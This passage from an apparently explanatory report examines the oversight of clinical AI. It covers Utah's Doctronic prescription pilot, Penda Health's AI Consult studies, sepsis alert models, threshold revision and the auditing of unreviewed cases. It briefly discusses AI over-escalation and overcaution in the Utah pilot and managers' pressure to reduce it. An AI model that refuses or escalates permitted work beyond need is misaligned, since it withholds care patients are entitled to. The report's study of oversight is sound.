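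Suppose a second physician had read all 72 recommendations and, like the first, questioned 9 per cent of them, or 6.5. The first physician would have questioned only 2.2 of these and approved the other 4.3. Both physicians would have approved 61.2 of the 72, or 85 per cent. If a question from either physician meant the case needed a clinician, escalation sensitivity would be 64 per cent.

The actual figure could be higher or lower, because the second physician may have been less strict. The state could check by arranging blinded second reviews of all disagreements and a random sample of approvals.

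Nonalgorithmic reports that Doctronic has publicly claimed 97 per cent agreement with human doctors. If this is the data sheet's figure, it is the share of cases in which at least one of two doctors agreed with the AI, which is a much easier test than agreement with a single doctor. Doctronic's own physicians made these judgements. They may have been conscientious, but their employer benefits when they agree with its AI. They also reviewed the AI's decisions instead of making their own first, so some of the agreement may be over-reliance.

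The physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a drug or a recent blood test, the AI could recommend a dangerous renewal and the physician could approve it, because both lacked that information. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found nothing in the public documents to show that the system can access laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write. Some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, need regular blood tests.

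The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs whether to require access to patients' existing health records, comparing the advantages of access with the information clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair, since a busy physician may also renew a drug without reading the whole record. But a physician in the patient's own clinic can at least open the record when something seems wrong.

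### 2,317 requests and fewer than 600 renewals

Later figures seem to contradict the 72 per cent. On 22 October 2026, the Utah public radio station KUER published data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained from the state. According to Nonalgorithmic's account of that report, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, or less than 26 per cent.

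The two percentages probably have different denominators. The data sheet covers cases in which the AI reached a recommendation that a physician could review. The 2,317 requests may include some from patients who failed the identity check, asked for a drug that wasn't on the list or gave up halfway. If the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of the cases it assessed throughout the nine months, 600 renewals would come from about 830 assessments, and nearly 1,500 requests would have ended before the AI reached a decision. The AI may also have become more cautious after May, which would lower the share of renewals.

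A clinic estimating how much work an agent will save should use the lower percentage, because patients whose requests fail still need a prescription from someone. The number of cases the agent assessed is the better denominator for evaluating its judgement.

"Completed by the AI" is also a misleading phrase if physicians were still approving every renewal, because the autonomous share was then zero.

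Two physicians disagreed with the AI over safety in 13 of the reviewed renewals. There were fewer than 600 renewals, so if physicians reviewed them all, the rate of disagreement was at least 2.2 per cent. That roughly matches the data sheet, where 3 per cent of recommendations had neither physician's approval. It is well above 1.2 per cent, the highest rate that a perfect record in 250 renewals would have left possible. In phase two, a patient might already have the drug by the time a physician raised such a concern.

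Doctronic also reports no adverse events. This is reassuring about the service as a whole, but physicians were there to catch the AI's mistakes, and the company can report only the harm it hears about.

The state's account is more cautious than the company's. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* mentions no serious safety incidents in an update after about three months. Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreements with physicians as none, minor or minor to moderate. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

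The pilot has stayed in phase one longer than its founders expected. In July, the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. In October, the Hungarian news report *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (Origo, 2026) still described a phase in which a doctor must approve every recommendation. It isn't clear when the pilot passed 250 patients, because the published figures count requests instead of patients, and Doctronic says that many patients renew two or three drugs. If it passed that number months ago, the state has treated 250 as a minimum, which would be sensible given the 13 safety concerns.

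### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They warned that automatic renewals could expose patients to side effects and drug interactions. The board's chair, family physician Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that he and his colleagues had learned of the pilot from the news. Speaking for himself, he said that when he sees patients after six months, their medical situation has often changed. The consumer group Public Citizen supported the board in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026).

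The state refused the next day. It argued mainly that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every renewal. It said several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and many of their suggestions had been included. It also invited the board to look at the pilot's agreement rates and escalations. In a separate statement, quoted in KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026), the Department of Commerce dismissed the concerns as "rooted in misperceptions" and said the law did not require it to consult the board.

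The state's reply answers the claim that unsupervised renewals put patients in immediate danger, but it responds less well to the board's concern about what happens once physicians stop approving each renewal. The case for safety will then rest on data that Doctronic's physicians produced in phase one. The board could review agreement rates and still not learn whether those physicians had missed anything.

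The dispute has led to some changes. Zach Boyd, director of the state's AI office, told Fierce Healthcare that the office had set up a joint working group with the board. The state has also removed two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

Independent review has taken longer. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* pointed out that the pilot began with no plans for an independent evaluation. In June, the office told Reason that it was exploring the use of outside auditors (*Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment*, 2026). By autumn, ten volunteer clinicians were reviewing Doctronic's results for the state. They could answer the question the data sheet leaves open if they judge both approved and disputed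 renewals before seeing the AI's decision. They would still need information from outside the interview to find what the AI failed to ask.

### Newer pilots in Utah

Utah has since approved pilots with different tasks and shorter stages. Nolla Health's AI began writing first-time acne prescriptions on 5 October 2026. HealthDay reports that the AI can choose from eight topical drugs.

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
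|---|---|---|
| Physicians review before release | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physicians review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Physicians review a monthly sample | 5–10% | At least 10% |
| Upper limit if the first stage has no errors | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Upper limit if the second stage has no errors | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The limits assume one prescription per patient. Nolla's stages provide less evidence than Doctronic's, but its errors should also do less harm. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, says the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, whereas wrongly renewing a blood thinner can cause a stroke or a serious bleed. Nolla's first stage may therefore be long enough, but Doctronic's looks short for the most dangerous drugs on its list.

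Nolla's reviews also differ from Doctronic's. Two physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage, according to The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already*. If they decide separately, the state will learn how often the second physician objects to a prescription the first approved. Nolla also met with the licensing board before its pilot began, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

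August AI will renew existing prescriptions for stable adults, much as Doctronic does. It will also screen patients for suicidal thoughts, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Expect Fitness will use AI to draft home exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems, and physical therapists will review the plans at first. Both companies need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight, so reaching a certain number of patients won't be enough. An earlier agreement covers Legion Health, whose AI handles renewals of some psychiatric drugs.

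*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on. Their pilots have not started yet. An agent inside a health system could have access to the laboratory results and physicians' notes that Doctronic's reviewers may lack, and the system's own physicians could decide some of the same cases without seeing the agent's output, which would make a proper silent trial possible.

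## How have thresholds been adjusted after launch?

A clinic may want to move an escalation threshold soon after launch because physicians complain about needless cases or somebody finds an error that got through. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, helped publish an unusually detailed account of such changes. Its tool, AI Consult, reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. AI Consult only advises, so its threshold determines when it interrupts a clinician, whereas an agent's threshold determines when it hands over a case. The trade-off is similar, because errors get through when there are too few warnings, and clinicians learn to ignore warnings when there are too many.

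### AI Consult before it had thresholds

Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship and usually works without a physician. The first version of AI Consult, launched in February 2024, gave advice only when the officer pressed a button and chose one of four prompts, according to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (2026).

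In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report that officers used this version in 46.8 per cent of consultations from July to September 2024. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 of those consultations. In 62 per cent, the officers changed nothing in response to the advice, although the panel found nearly all of it consistent with local guidelines. The AI gave potentially harmful advice in 115 consultations, and at least part of that advice appeared in the final notes of 67 of them (58 per cent). The officers therefore seem to have ignored much good advice and followed much bad advice. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed as a result.

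Penda's own staff had audited 100 randomly chosen cases during the early deployment and found no unsafe advice in the 99 that were usable. If the true rate had been 7.8 per cent, as the panel later found, the chance of seeing none would have been about one in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers probably judged harm differently, or the cases differed. The audit's choice of reference standard mattered because the audit helped persuade Penda's leaders to expand the tool.

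### Thresholds written in words

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which Penda introduced in January 2025. It runs automatically when an officer finishes a section of the notes, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, and returns one of three colours. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red warning opens on the screen, and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing but can still leave the decision unchanged.

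AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, which assigns colours by following written instructions that define each colour and give examples, rather than by applying a numerical cutoff. Penda changes a threshold by rewriting those instructions, and the effects are harder to predict than those of moving a cutoff. Raising a cutoff from 0.95 to 0.98 can only affect cases that scored between the two, while a new sentence in the instructions might also change the colour of unrelated cases.

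Testing before launch led to several changes. Penda added examples so that missing vital signs, such as temperature or heart rate, produced a red warning. It became more lenient about gaps in the patient's history because acting on all of those warnings, though they were reasonable, would have required officers to write far more than they were used to. Penda also changed when the warnings arrived. It had first planned to check the notes as the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

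Officers in half of the study group started using the tool on 30 January 2025, and the first month served as an introductory period. They told Penda that AI Consult asked for tests the clinics didn't offer and for details they didn't routinely collect, so Penda revised the instructions again. Staff who watched officers at work found that warnings came too late to use because so many requests were reaching the model at once. Earlier testing had missed this problem. Penda rewrote the code and brought the average response time below three seconds. Officers rated only one response in eight. Of those, they marked about 13 per cent as unhelpful in the first two weeks and between 4 and 7 per cent later.

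### Visits left in red

Penda's main measure of the tool's use was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check of at least one section was still red. AI Consult also ran silently for officers without access to it, so Penda could calculate their rate too.

At the start, the rate was 35 to 40 per cent in both groups. Officers who never saw the warnings ended up with about as many red visits as those who did, so the warnings were making almost no difference. Without the silent comparison, managers might have concluded that officers were resolving most of the serious problems the AI found.

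In March, Penda began actively promoting the tool. Respected officers at each clinic coached their colleagues every week and showed them how they used the tool themselves. Clinical leaders presented real cases in which a red warning had improved care. Penda also told each officer their left-in-red rate and how it ranked among their colleagues'. By the end of the study on 18 April, the rate had fallen to 20 per cent among officers with the tool but stayed at 40 per cent among those without it.

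Part of the fall came from officers triggering fewer warnings in the first place. The share of visits in which a section was red at its first check fell from 45 to 35 per cent among officers with the tool but hardly changed in the other group. The officers who left the most visits in red got worse towards the end, which Korom and colleagues attribute to a general lack of engagement.

The left-in-red rate measures agreement with the AI, so ranking officers by it encourages them to accept wrong warnings as well as right ones. An officer can also turn a warning green by adding a sentence to the notes without changing the patient's care. By the end, notes in the AI group were about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group.

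Penda could partly check the colours against independent judgments. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated 5,666 visits for errors. The table gives the share of visits with an error, by the last colour for that section:

| Last colour | Diagnosis | Treatment | Investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
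| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

The colours ranked the visits correctly for diagnosis and treatment. They carried no information about investigations (the tests an officer ordered), so a stricter or looser threshold there would only have changed the number of warnings. Green was also weak reassurance, since a third of the visits with a green treatment plan contained a treatment error.

### Fewer errors, at the cost of longer visits

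Korom and colleagues compared error rates across nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics, using the physicians' ratings of the sample. The reduction was larger after the introductory month for three of the four types of error:

| Fewer errors with AI Consult (95% interval) | Introductory month | Main period |
|---|---|---|
| History | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Investigations | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
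| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

Treatment errors in the main period were about seven percentage points less common with the tool, and diagnostic errors were five to six points less common. Korom and colleagues credit the champions and coaching for much of the improvement between the first month and the main period. That is plausible, but Penda had also revised the warnings, fixed the delays and given officers a month of practice. The study can't separate these causes, and the intervals for the two periods overlap.

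The physicians rated written notes, so better note-taking may account for some of the gain. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Penda and OpenAI employees ran the study, with funding from OpenAI.

The extra care lengthened the median visit from 13.0 minutes without the tool to 16.4 minutes with it. In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 per cent in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40 per cent of patients answered the call.

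Two patients died in cases that Penda reviewed for safety. One was a young adult with chest pain. AI Consult generated several red warnings in the background, but the officer did not have access to the tool. The other was an infant with low oxygen whose officer did have access. The tool recommended oxygen, but this was during the introductory period, when red warnings did not yet appear reliably. The software also did not record when officers acknowledged warnings, so nobody knows whether the officer saw this one. A clinic needs a log of what appeared on the screen to determine whether an officer rejected a warning or never saw it.

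### The randomised trial of AI Consult

Four days after that study ended, a team that included three of its researchers began a trial with patients' health as its main outcome. The trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failure included a return visit for unresolved symptoms, emergency care, a missed diagnosis or death within 14 days.

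Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the AI, with a 95 per cent interval from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23 per cent decrease in treatment failures, but the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the AI. The adjustment could reverse the direction because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. Because the estimate depends so heavily on the adjustment, it is weak evidence of a benefit.

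The trial was large enough to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2 to 1 per cent, which was an optimistic effect to expect from a tool that only gives advice. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Some officers in the group without AI Consult had probably used it in the earlier study, and anything they had learned from it would have reduced the difference between the groups.

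The trial did find better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans, as judged by six Kenyan family physicians. They also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated the advice safe and appropriate in 91.8 per cent of them, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2 per cent. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

The panel judged the officers' decisions unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Officers ignored the advice in 232 cases, so they had followed some or all of it in at least 484 of the cases judged unjustified. A log that counted partial agreement as acceptance would have recorded 77 per cent of all decisions as acceptances, including most of those the panel judged unjustified.

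The 23 per cent of red warnings that officers ignored in the trial is not directly comparable with the 20 per cent of visits left in red at the end of the earlier study, because the first is a share of warnings and the second a share of all visits. The trial also added no incentives to use the tool, whereas Penda had been coaching and ranking officers in the earlier study. Neither study randomly assigned officers to different thresholds, so neither shows how much any change to the warnings helped.

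### A threshold chosen to fit the workload

Hospitals had faced the same problem with numerical scores. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, developed an alert for patients on ordinary wards who might soon need intensive care. Kipnis and colleagues (2016) evaluated it at a threshold that would produce one new alert a day on a unit of 35 patients. At that threshold it identified 49 per cent of the patients who went on to deteriorate, compared with 40 per cent for NEWS, a simpler score based on vital signs. Kaiser started from what staff could handle and accepted that the alert would miss about half the cases, whereas the cost rule would start from the harm of a missed case and then adjust for staffing.

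Kaiser also kept most alerts away from the wards. Nurses in a remote centre read the patient's record first and called the hospital's rapid response nurse if the alert seemed to matter. After a pilot in two hospitals, Kaiser introduced the system at others in stages. Escobar and colleagues reported in 2020 that once the system was active, patients who reached the threshold were 16 per cent less likely to die within 30 days than similar patients had been before. Kaiser did not randomise the hospitals, and the result reflects the whole arrangement, including the extra nurses, so a hospital that copied only the threshold shouldn't expect the same benefit.

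Newer scores rank patients more accurately. Edelson and colleagues (2024) compared scores at seven hospitals and found that eCART, a machine-learning score, ranked a deteriorating patient above a stable one about 90 per cent of the time, versus 83 per cent for NEWS. A hospital that switches to a better score could catch more patients with the same number of alerts, but it would have to find a new cutoff.

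### The Epic Sepsis Model and COMPOSER

Changing the threshold can't fix a score that ranks patients poorly. In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays. At a cutoff within the range that Epic recommended, the model produced alerts in 18 per cent of stays but missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis. Only 12 per cent of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. Lowering the cutoff would have caught more patients with sepsis but added to the already high number of false alarms, while raising it would have missed even more patients.

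Epic released an overhauled model in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. The Michigan figures don't describe the new version, because the model changed as well as the threshold.

COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, avoids some false alarms by making no prediction for unfamiliar cases. It compares each patient's data with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis, and labels the case indeterminate if it resembles neither group closely enough. Boussina and colleagues reported in 2024 that deaths among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments began using it. As in the outcome studies of TREWS, other differences in care may explain part of the improvement. Staff need to know when the model has made no prediction, because they could mistake the lack of an alert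 for a low risk.

When a prediction is uncertain, a 2025 successor, COMPOSER-LLM, uses a language model to check the clinical notes for signs of sepsis or of conditions that resemble it. The notes can settle some borderline cases that would otherwise depend on a cutoff alone. Shashikumar and colleagues report that the system detected 72 per cent of sepsis cases and that 53 per cent of its alerts were correct.

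### A procedure for revising a threshold

These deployments suggest a procedure for changing a threshold. Suppose physicians in the hypothetical clinic are falling behind, and the managers want to lower the threshold from 0.98 to 0.967. By the earlier calculation, the agent would then complete about 50 of the 300 renewals that physicians now review each month.

The managers should first record why they are making the change and what they expect from it. Here, they expect escalations to fall from 300 to 250 and one or two of the 50 newly completed renewals to be wrong. Without this record, they could later call the change a success because override rates fell or physicians felt happier, even if the queue was as long as before.

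Next, the clinic should apply the new setting to stored cases. The old and new thresholds treat most requests the same way, so reviewers need to judge only the cases that would switch. Over three months, about 150 cases would switch, and about four of those would probably be wrong. A rewritten prompt like Penda's could move cases in both directions, so the clinic would have to rerun every stored case and review each one whose outcome changed. Stored cases can't show how patients would answer a new question or how physicians would react to a different queue.

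The clinic can then run both settings on live requests, with only the old one affecting care. Penda's silent mode was similar. The clinic can see how many cases the new setting would escalate on the busiest day and whether the software is fast enough. As in the clinic's first silent trial, this can compare only the agent's decisions, not the questions it asks patients.

The clinic can then release the new setting to some of its staff or sites. Randomising individual clinicians, as Penda did, makes the groups more similar, but colleagues can learn from one another. One Penda officer thought better notes were spreading to colleagues who didn't have the tool. Randomising whole sites reduces this problem but requires enough sites to balance out their differences. During the test, the clinic should avoid starting new training or changing the software for the same group, or it won't know which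 change had an effect. It should also check who has the new setting. In the trial, Agweyu and colleagues found that a configuration error had briefly given AI Consult to some officers in the comparison group.

Before the release, the managers should agree on what would make them restore the old threshold. They could restore it if four or more of the first 50 newly completed renewals are wrong. If the true error rate in that group is 2.7 per cent, as the scores predict, there is only about a 5 per cent chance that they would restore it unnecessarily. If the true rate is 10 per cent, the chance that they would restore it is about 75 per cent. As in the staged rollout, a single dangerous error should also be enough to restore it.

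A clinic can reverse a change quickly only if it has kept the old version and someone has the authority to restore it. In the trial, Agweyu and colleagues kept AI Consult's colour definitions in a version-controlled prompt, which made it possible to return to earlier wording. The University of Michigan switched off its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed its patient population and the model was producing false alarms, according to a 2021 letter by Finlayson and colleagues. Staff return to their usual care when an alert is switched off. An agent that completes renewals needs a different fallback, such as escalating every request, and the clinic needs enough available physicians to handle them.

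### Why old acceptance figures don't carry over

After a threshold changes, clinicians review a different mix of cases, so their acceptance and override rates can change even if their judgment doesn't. Suppose the clinic tightens its threshold instead, and escalations double from 300 to 600 a month. The agent was more confident about the extra cases, so a smaller share of them are wrong. Suppose also that physicians override 60 per cent of wrong proposals and 10 per cent of right ones under either threshold, as in the first two columns below. In the third column, they override only 45 per cent of wrong proposals.

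| Per month | Old threshold | Stricter threshold, same vigilance | Stricter threshold, less vigilance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 300 | 600 | 600 |
| Wrong proposals among them | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong proposals overridden | 18 | 24 | 18 |
| Right proposals overridden | 27 | 56 | 56 |
| Override rate | 15.0% | 13.3% | 12.3% |
| Wrong renewals that reach patients | 22 | 16 | 22 |

If physicians are equally vigilant, the override rate falls from 15.0 to 13.3 per cent only because the new cases are easier. The last row includes the ten wrong renewals that the agent completed by itself under the old threshold. In the third column, physicians read twice as many cases, but patients are no safer.

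Vigilance will probably fall somewhat, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner and need more evidence before they report a find.

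Rarity affects trained specialists too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) had radiologists read a set of mammograms both mixed into a hospital's routine screening, where cancer is rare, and in a test where half the cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in routine screening and 12 per cent in the test. Physicians checking prescriptions may behave differently from people searching images, and the size of the effect on reviews of AI drafts is uncertain. But trials in which half the AI's advice is wrong may understate how often physicians would miss the errors of an agent that is wrong once in a hundred cases.

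A new model version causes the same problem. If it makes half as many errors, physicians will see fewer wrong proposals and may miss a larger share of those that remain. Its scores may also mean something different, so a cutoff of 0.98 can select different cases than before. Korom and colleagues designed AI Consult so that Penda could easily replace GPT-4o with another model. But Penda would learn little about the new model from the 4.2 per cent of red warnings with unsafe or inappropriate advice, or from the officers' responses to them. Agweyu and colleagues therefore describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time.

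The clinic should therefore start a new series of acceptance figures after each change and log the threshold as well as the software version. If only the threshold has changed, the clinic can still compare cases that both settings would escalate, which in the example are the 300 that scored below 0.98. If physicians used to override 60 per cent of the wrong proposals among these cases and now override 45 per cent, the mix of cases can't explain the fall, but a heavier workload, greater trust or the rarity of errors might. After a change of model, the clinic can give physicians the same planted errors as before, at the same frequency, to see whether their vigilance has changed.

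### A proposed set of measures for supervised clinical AI

Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, propose measures that a clinic could track through such changes. They argue that hospitals should treat clinical AI like a measuring instrument, which needs calibration before use and regular checks afterwards. The system's authority would grow in three stages, from raising alerts to recommending actions and finally to carrying out a limited range of tasks under supervision. Several of their measures bear directly on thresholds:

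| Proposed measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Escalation precision | Share of escalations that needed a higher level of review |
| Override rate | Share of AI outputs that a human reviewer changed |
| Review burden index | Average time per reviewed case |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Critical cases compared with all cases that reach human reviewers |
| Calibration error | Gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy |
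| Operational stability index | Variation in the main measures over time |

In their design, a case can escalate from a cheap model to a more capable one before it reaches a person. Their escalation precision therefore isn't the share of escalated cases that needed a clinician, which a clinic would have to calculate separately.

Nobody has yet validated this proposal. Zabolotnii and colleagues call it a conceptual framework and leave the exact measurement methods and acceptable values to later work. They report no data from a clinic that has used the measures.

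The set also lacks a measure of the cases that the agent should have escalated but didn't, which matters when a clinic changes a threshold. In the earlier example of 100 renewals, 20 of which needed a clinician, a looser threshold cut escalations from 30 to ten. Eight of those ten needed a clinician, so escalation precision would rise from 53 to 80 per cent, and physicians would have a third as many cases to read. But missed cases would triple from four to 12, and none of the proposed measures would directly record the increase. A clinic that adopts the set should add escalation sensitivity and the over-reliance rate.

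## Which failures stay hidden, and how are they found?

In an exceptions-only arrangement, clinicians see the cases the agent escalates, and nobody reviews the rest. A physician notices a needlessly escalated renewal and can complain, but when the agent wrongly completes a renewal, no clinician overrides it and the log shows an ordinary renewal. Managers therefore hear much more about needless escalations than about missed dangers.

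Suppose an agent receives 10,000 renewal requests, escalates 3,000 and completes 7,000, of which 1 per cent are wrong. Physicians judge 900 of the escalations unnecessary, so the managers loosen the threshold, and later loosen it again:

| | At first | After one change | After two changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 3,000 | 2,500 | 2,200 |
| Escalations judged unnecessary | 900 (30%) | 410 (16%) | 170 (8%) |
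| Completed without review | 7,000 | 7,500 | 7,800 |
| Wrong renewals among them | 70 | 80 | 140 |

The managers can see every row except the last, and those rows all suggest progress. The first change adds ten errors in 500 cases, while the second adds 60 in 300 because the agent is now completing cases where its confidence is lower.

Utah may face this pressure later. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state calling overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. The state says reducing overcaution would eventually improve access to care, but it isn't in a hurry to do so. The state can weigh both kinds of error while physicians review every renewal, but once they review only a small monthly sample, most of the evidence will be about overcaution.

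Physicians can also be wrong when they call an escalation unnecessary. In 17 cases in the home-monitoring study *From Days to Minutes*, the agent chose a grade at least two levels more urgent than most clinicians had. Two physicians reviewed these cases again and upheld 88 to 94 per cent of the agent's escalations. An automated analysis found that in 20 of the 105 apparent over-escalations, the agent had responded to a trend over several days that no single reading would show.

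Statisticians call the underlying difficulty the selective labels problem. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, describe it as a bias that arises when past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a court never learns whether a defendant it detained would have committed a crime if released. A clinic has an advantage over a court because reviewers can judge a renewal after it is completed.

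Without such reviews, statistical corrections need strong assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact error rates only by assuming that unreviewed cases resemble reviewed ones with the same recorded data, and that every kind of case has some chance of review. A fixed threshold violates the second assumption because nobody reviews the cases above it. Auditing a random sample of completed cases gives each one a chance of review.

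### How many completed cases should a clinic audit?

If 70 of the 7,000 completed renewals are wrong, reviewers who audit a random sample of 140 will find 1.4 errors on average, but they have about a one in four chance of finding none (0.99^140 ≈ 0.24). They need to audit about 299 cases to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

Finding an error is much easier than measuring the error rate. Three errors in 299 cases would be consistent with a rate of about 0.2 to 2.9 per cent, or roughly 15 to 200 wrong renewals among the 7,000. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) suggests reviewing about 1,000 cases for a serious harm that occurs 1 per cent of the time, so that reviewers can expect to see ten instances. The paper describes this as the minimum for detection and too few for a precise estimate.

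A clinic can find more errors with the same effort by oversampling risky cases. Suppose 1,000 of the completed renewals were for patients who had recently visited another clinic, and 40 of these are wrong, compared with 30 of the other 6,000. If reviewers read 100 from the first group and 40 from the second, the chance of finding no errors is about 1 per cent, compared with 24 per cent if they read 140 chosen at random from all 7,000.

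The sample then contains too many risky cases, so reviewers have to weight the results. Each audited case stands for the size of its group divided by the number audited. With 200 audits in each group, they would expect to find:

| | Recent visit elsewhere | Other patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed renewals | 1,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 |
| Audited | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Errors found | 8 | 1 | 9 |
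| Renewals each audited case stands for | 5 | 30 | |
| Estimated errors | 40 | 30 | 70 |

Without the weights, nine errors in 400 cases would suggest about 158 errors in all. The distortion can be just as large with real data. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), a study outside medicine, researchers checked an automatic scorer's flags on language models' answers. Only 67 per cent of the flags were right in a sample of hard examples, compared with 23 of 24 in a representative sample.

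*Don't Match the Noise* (2026) notes that cases with a small chance of selection get large weights. One more error among the other patients would raise the clinic's estimate from 70 to 100. Oversampling therefore finds more errors but hardly improves the estimate of their total. The estimate's standard error, or typical distance from the truth, is about 32 errors with oversampling, compared with 34 for a random sample of 400.

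Auditing the same number of answers at each confidence level can make the estimate worse. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tested ways to divide 200 audits of GPT-5.5's exam answers among confidence levels. The estimate was typically off by 4.56 percentage points when each level got the same number of audits, and by 2.46 points when audits were proportional to the number of answers at each level. A clinic should decide in advance whether it mainly wants to find errors or estimate how common they are.

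Estimates of escalation sensitivity need weighting too. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* warns of bias when researchers review equal numbers of cases that an algorithm did and did not flag. In the example, before any change to the threshold, 2,170 requests needed a clinician and the agent missed 70 of them, or 3.2 per cent. If reviewers read 500 escalated and 500 completed requests, they would find about 350 correct escalations and five missed ones. Without weighting, the miss rate would appear to be only 1.4 per cent.

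Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, applied this method to clinical AI. Seven AI systems worked through patients' records in stages, deciding what to do at each stage based on the information available. An AI judge rated every decision. People with clinical backgrounds then reviewed 300 of the 1,289 complete runs, in a selection favouring runs the judge had flagged. Senior physicians settled the large disagreements and checked a random 10 per cent of the other decisions, in case the reviewers had agreed on a mistake.

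After weighting, the human reviewers considered 23.5 per cent of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 50.0 per cent for the AI judge. An AI judge can help choose which cases people should read, but a clinic shouldn't use the judge's ratings as the error rate.

### Confident errors and repeated errors

An agent can be confidently wrong about cases unlike those it learned from. The Epic Sepsis Model is a documented example from older software. Zhu, Gou and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology*, attribute much of its failure to training on curated historical records, which relied on billing codes instead of the signs of sepsis available at the time. Researchers found the missed patients by identifying sepsis cases independently of the alerts.

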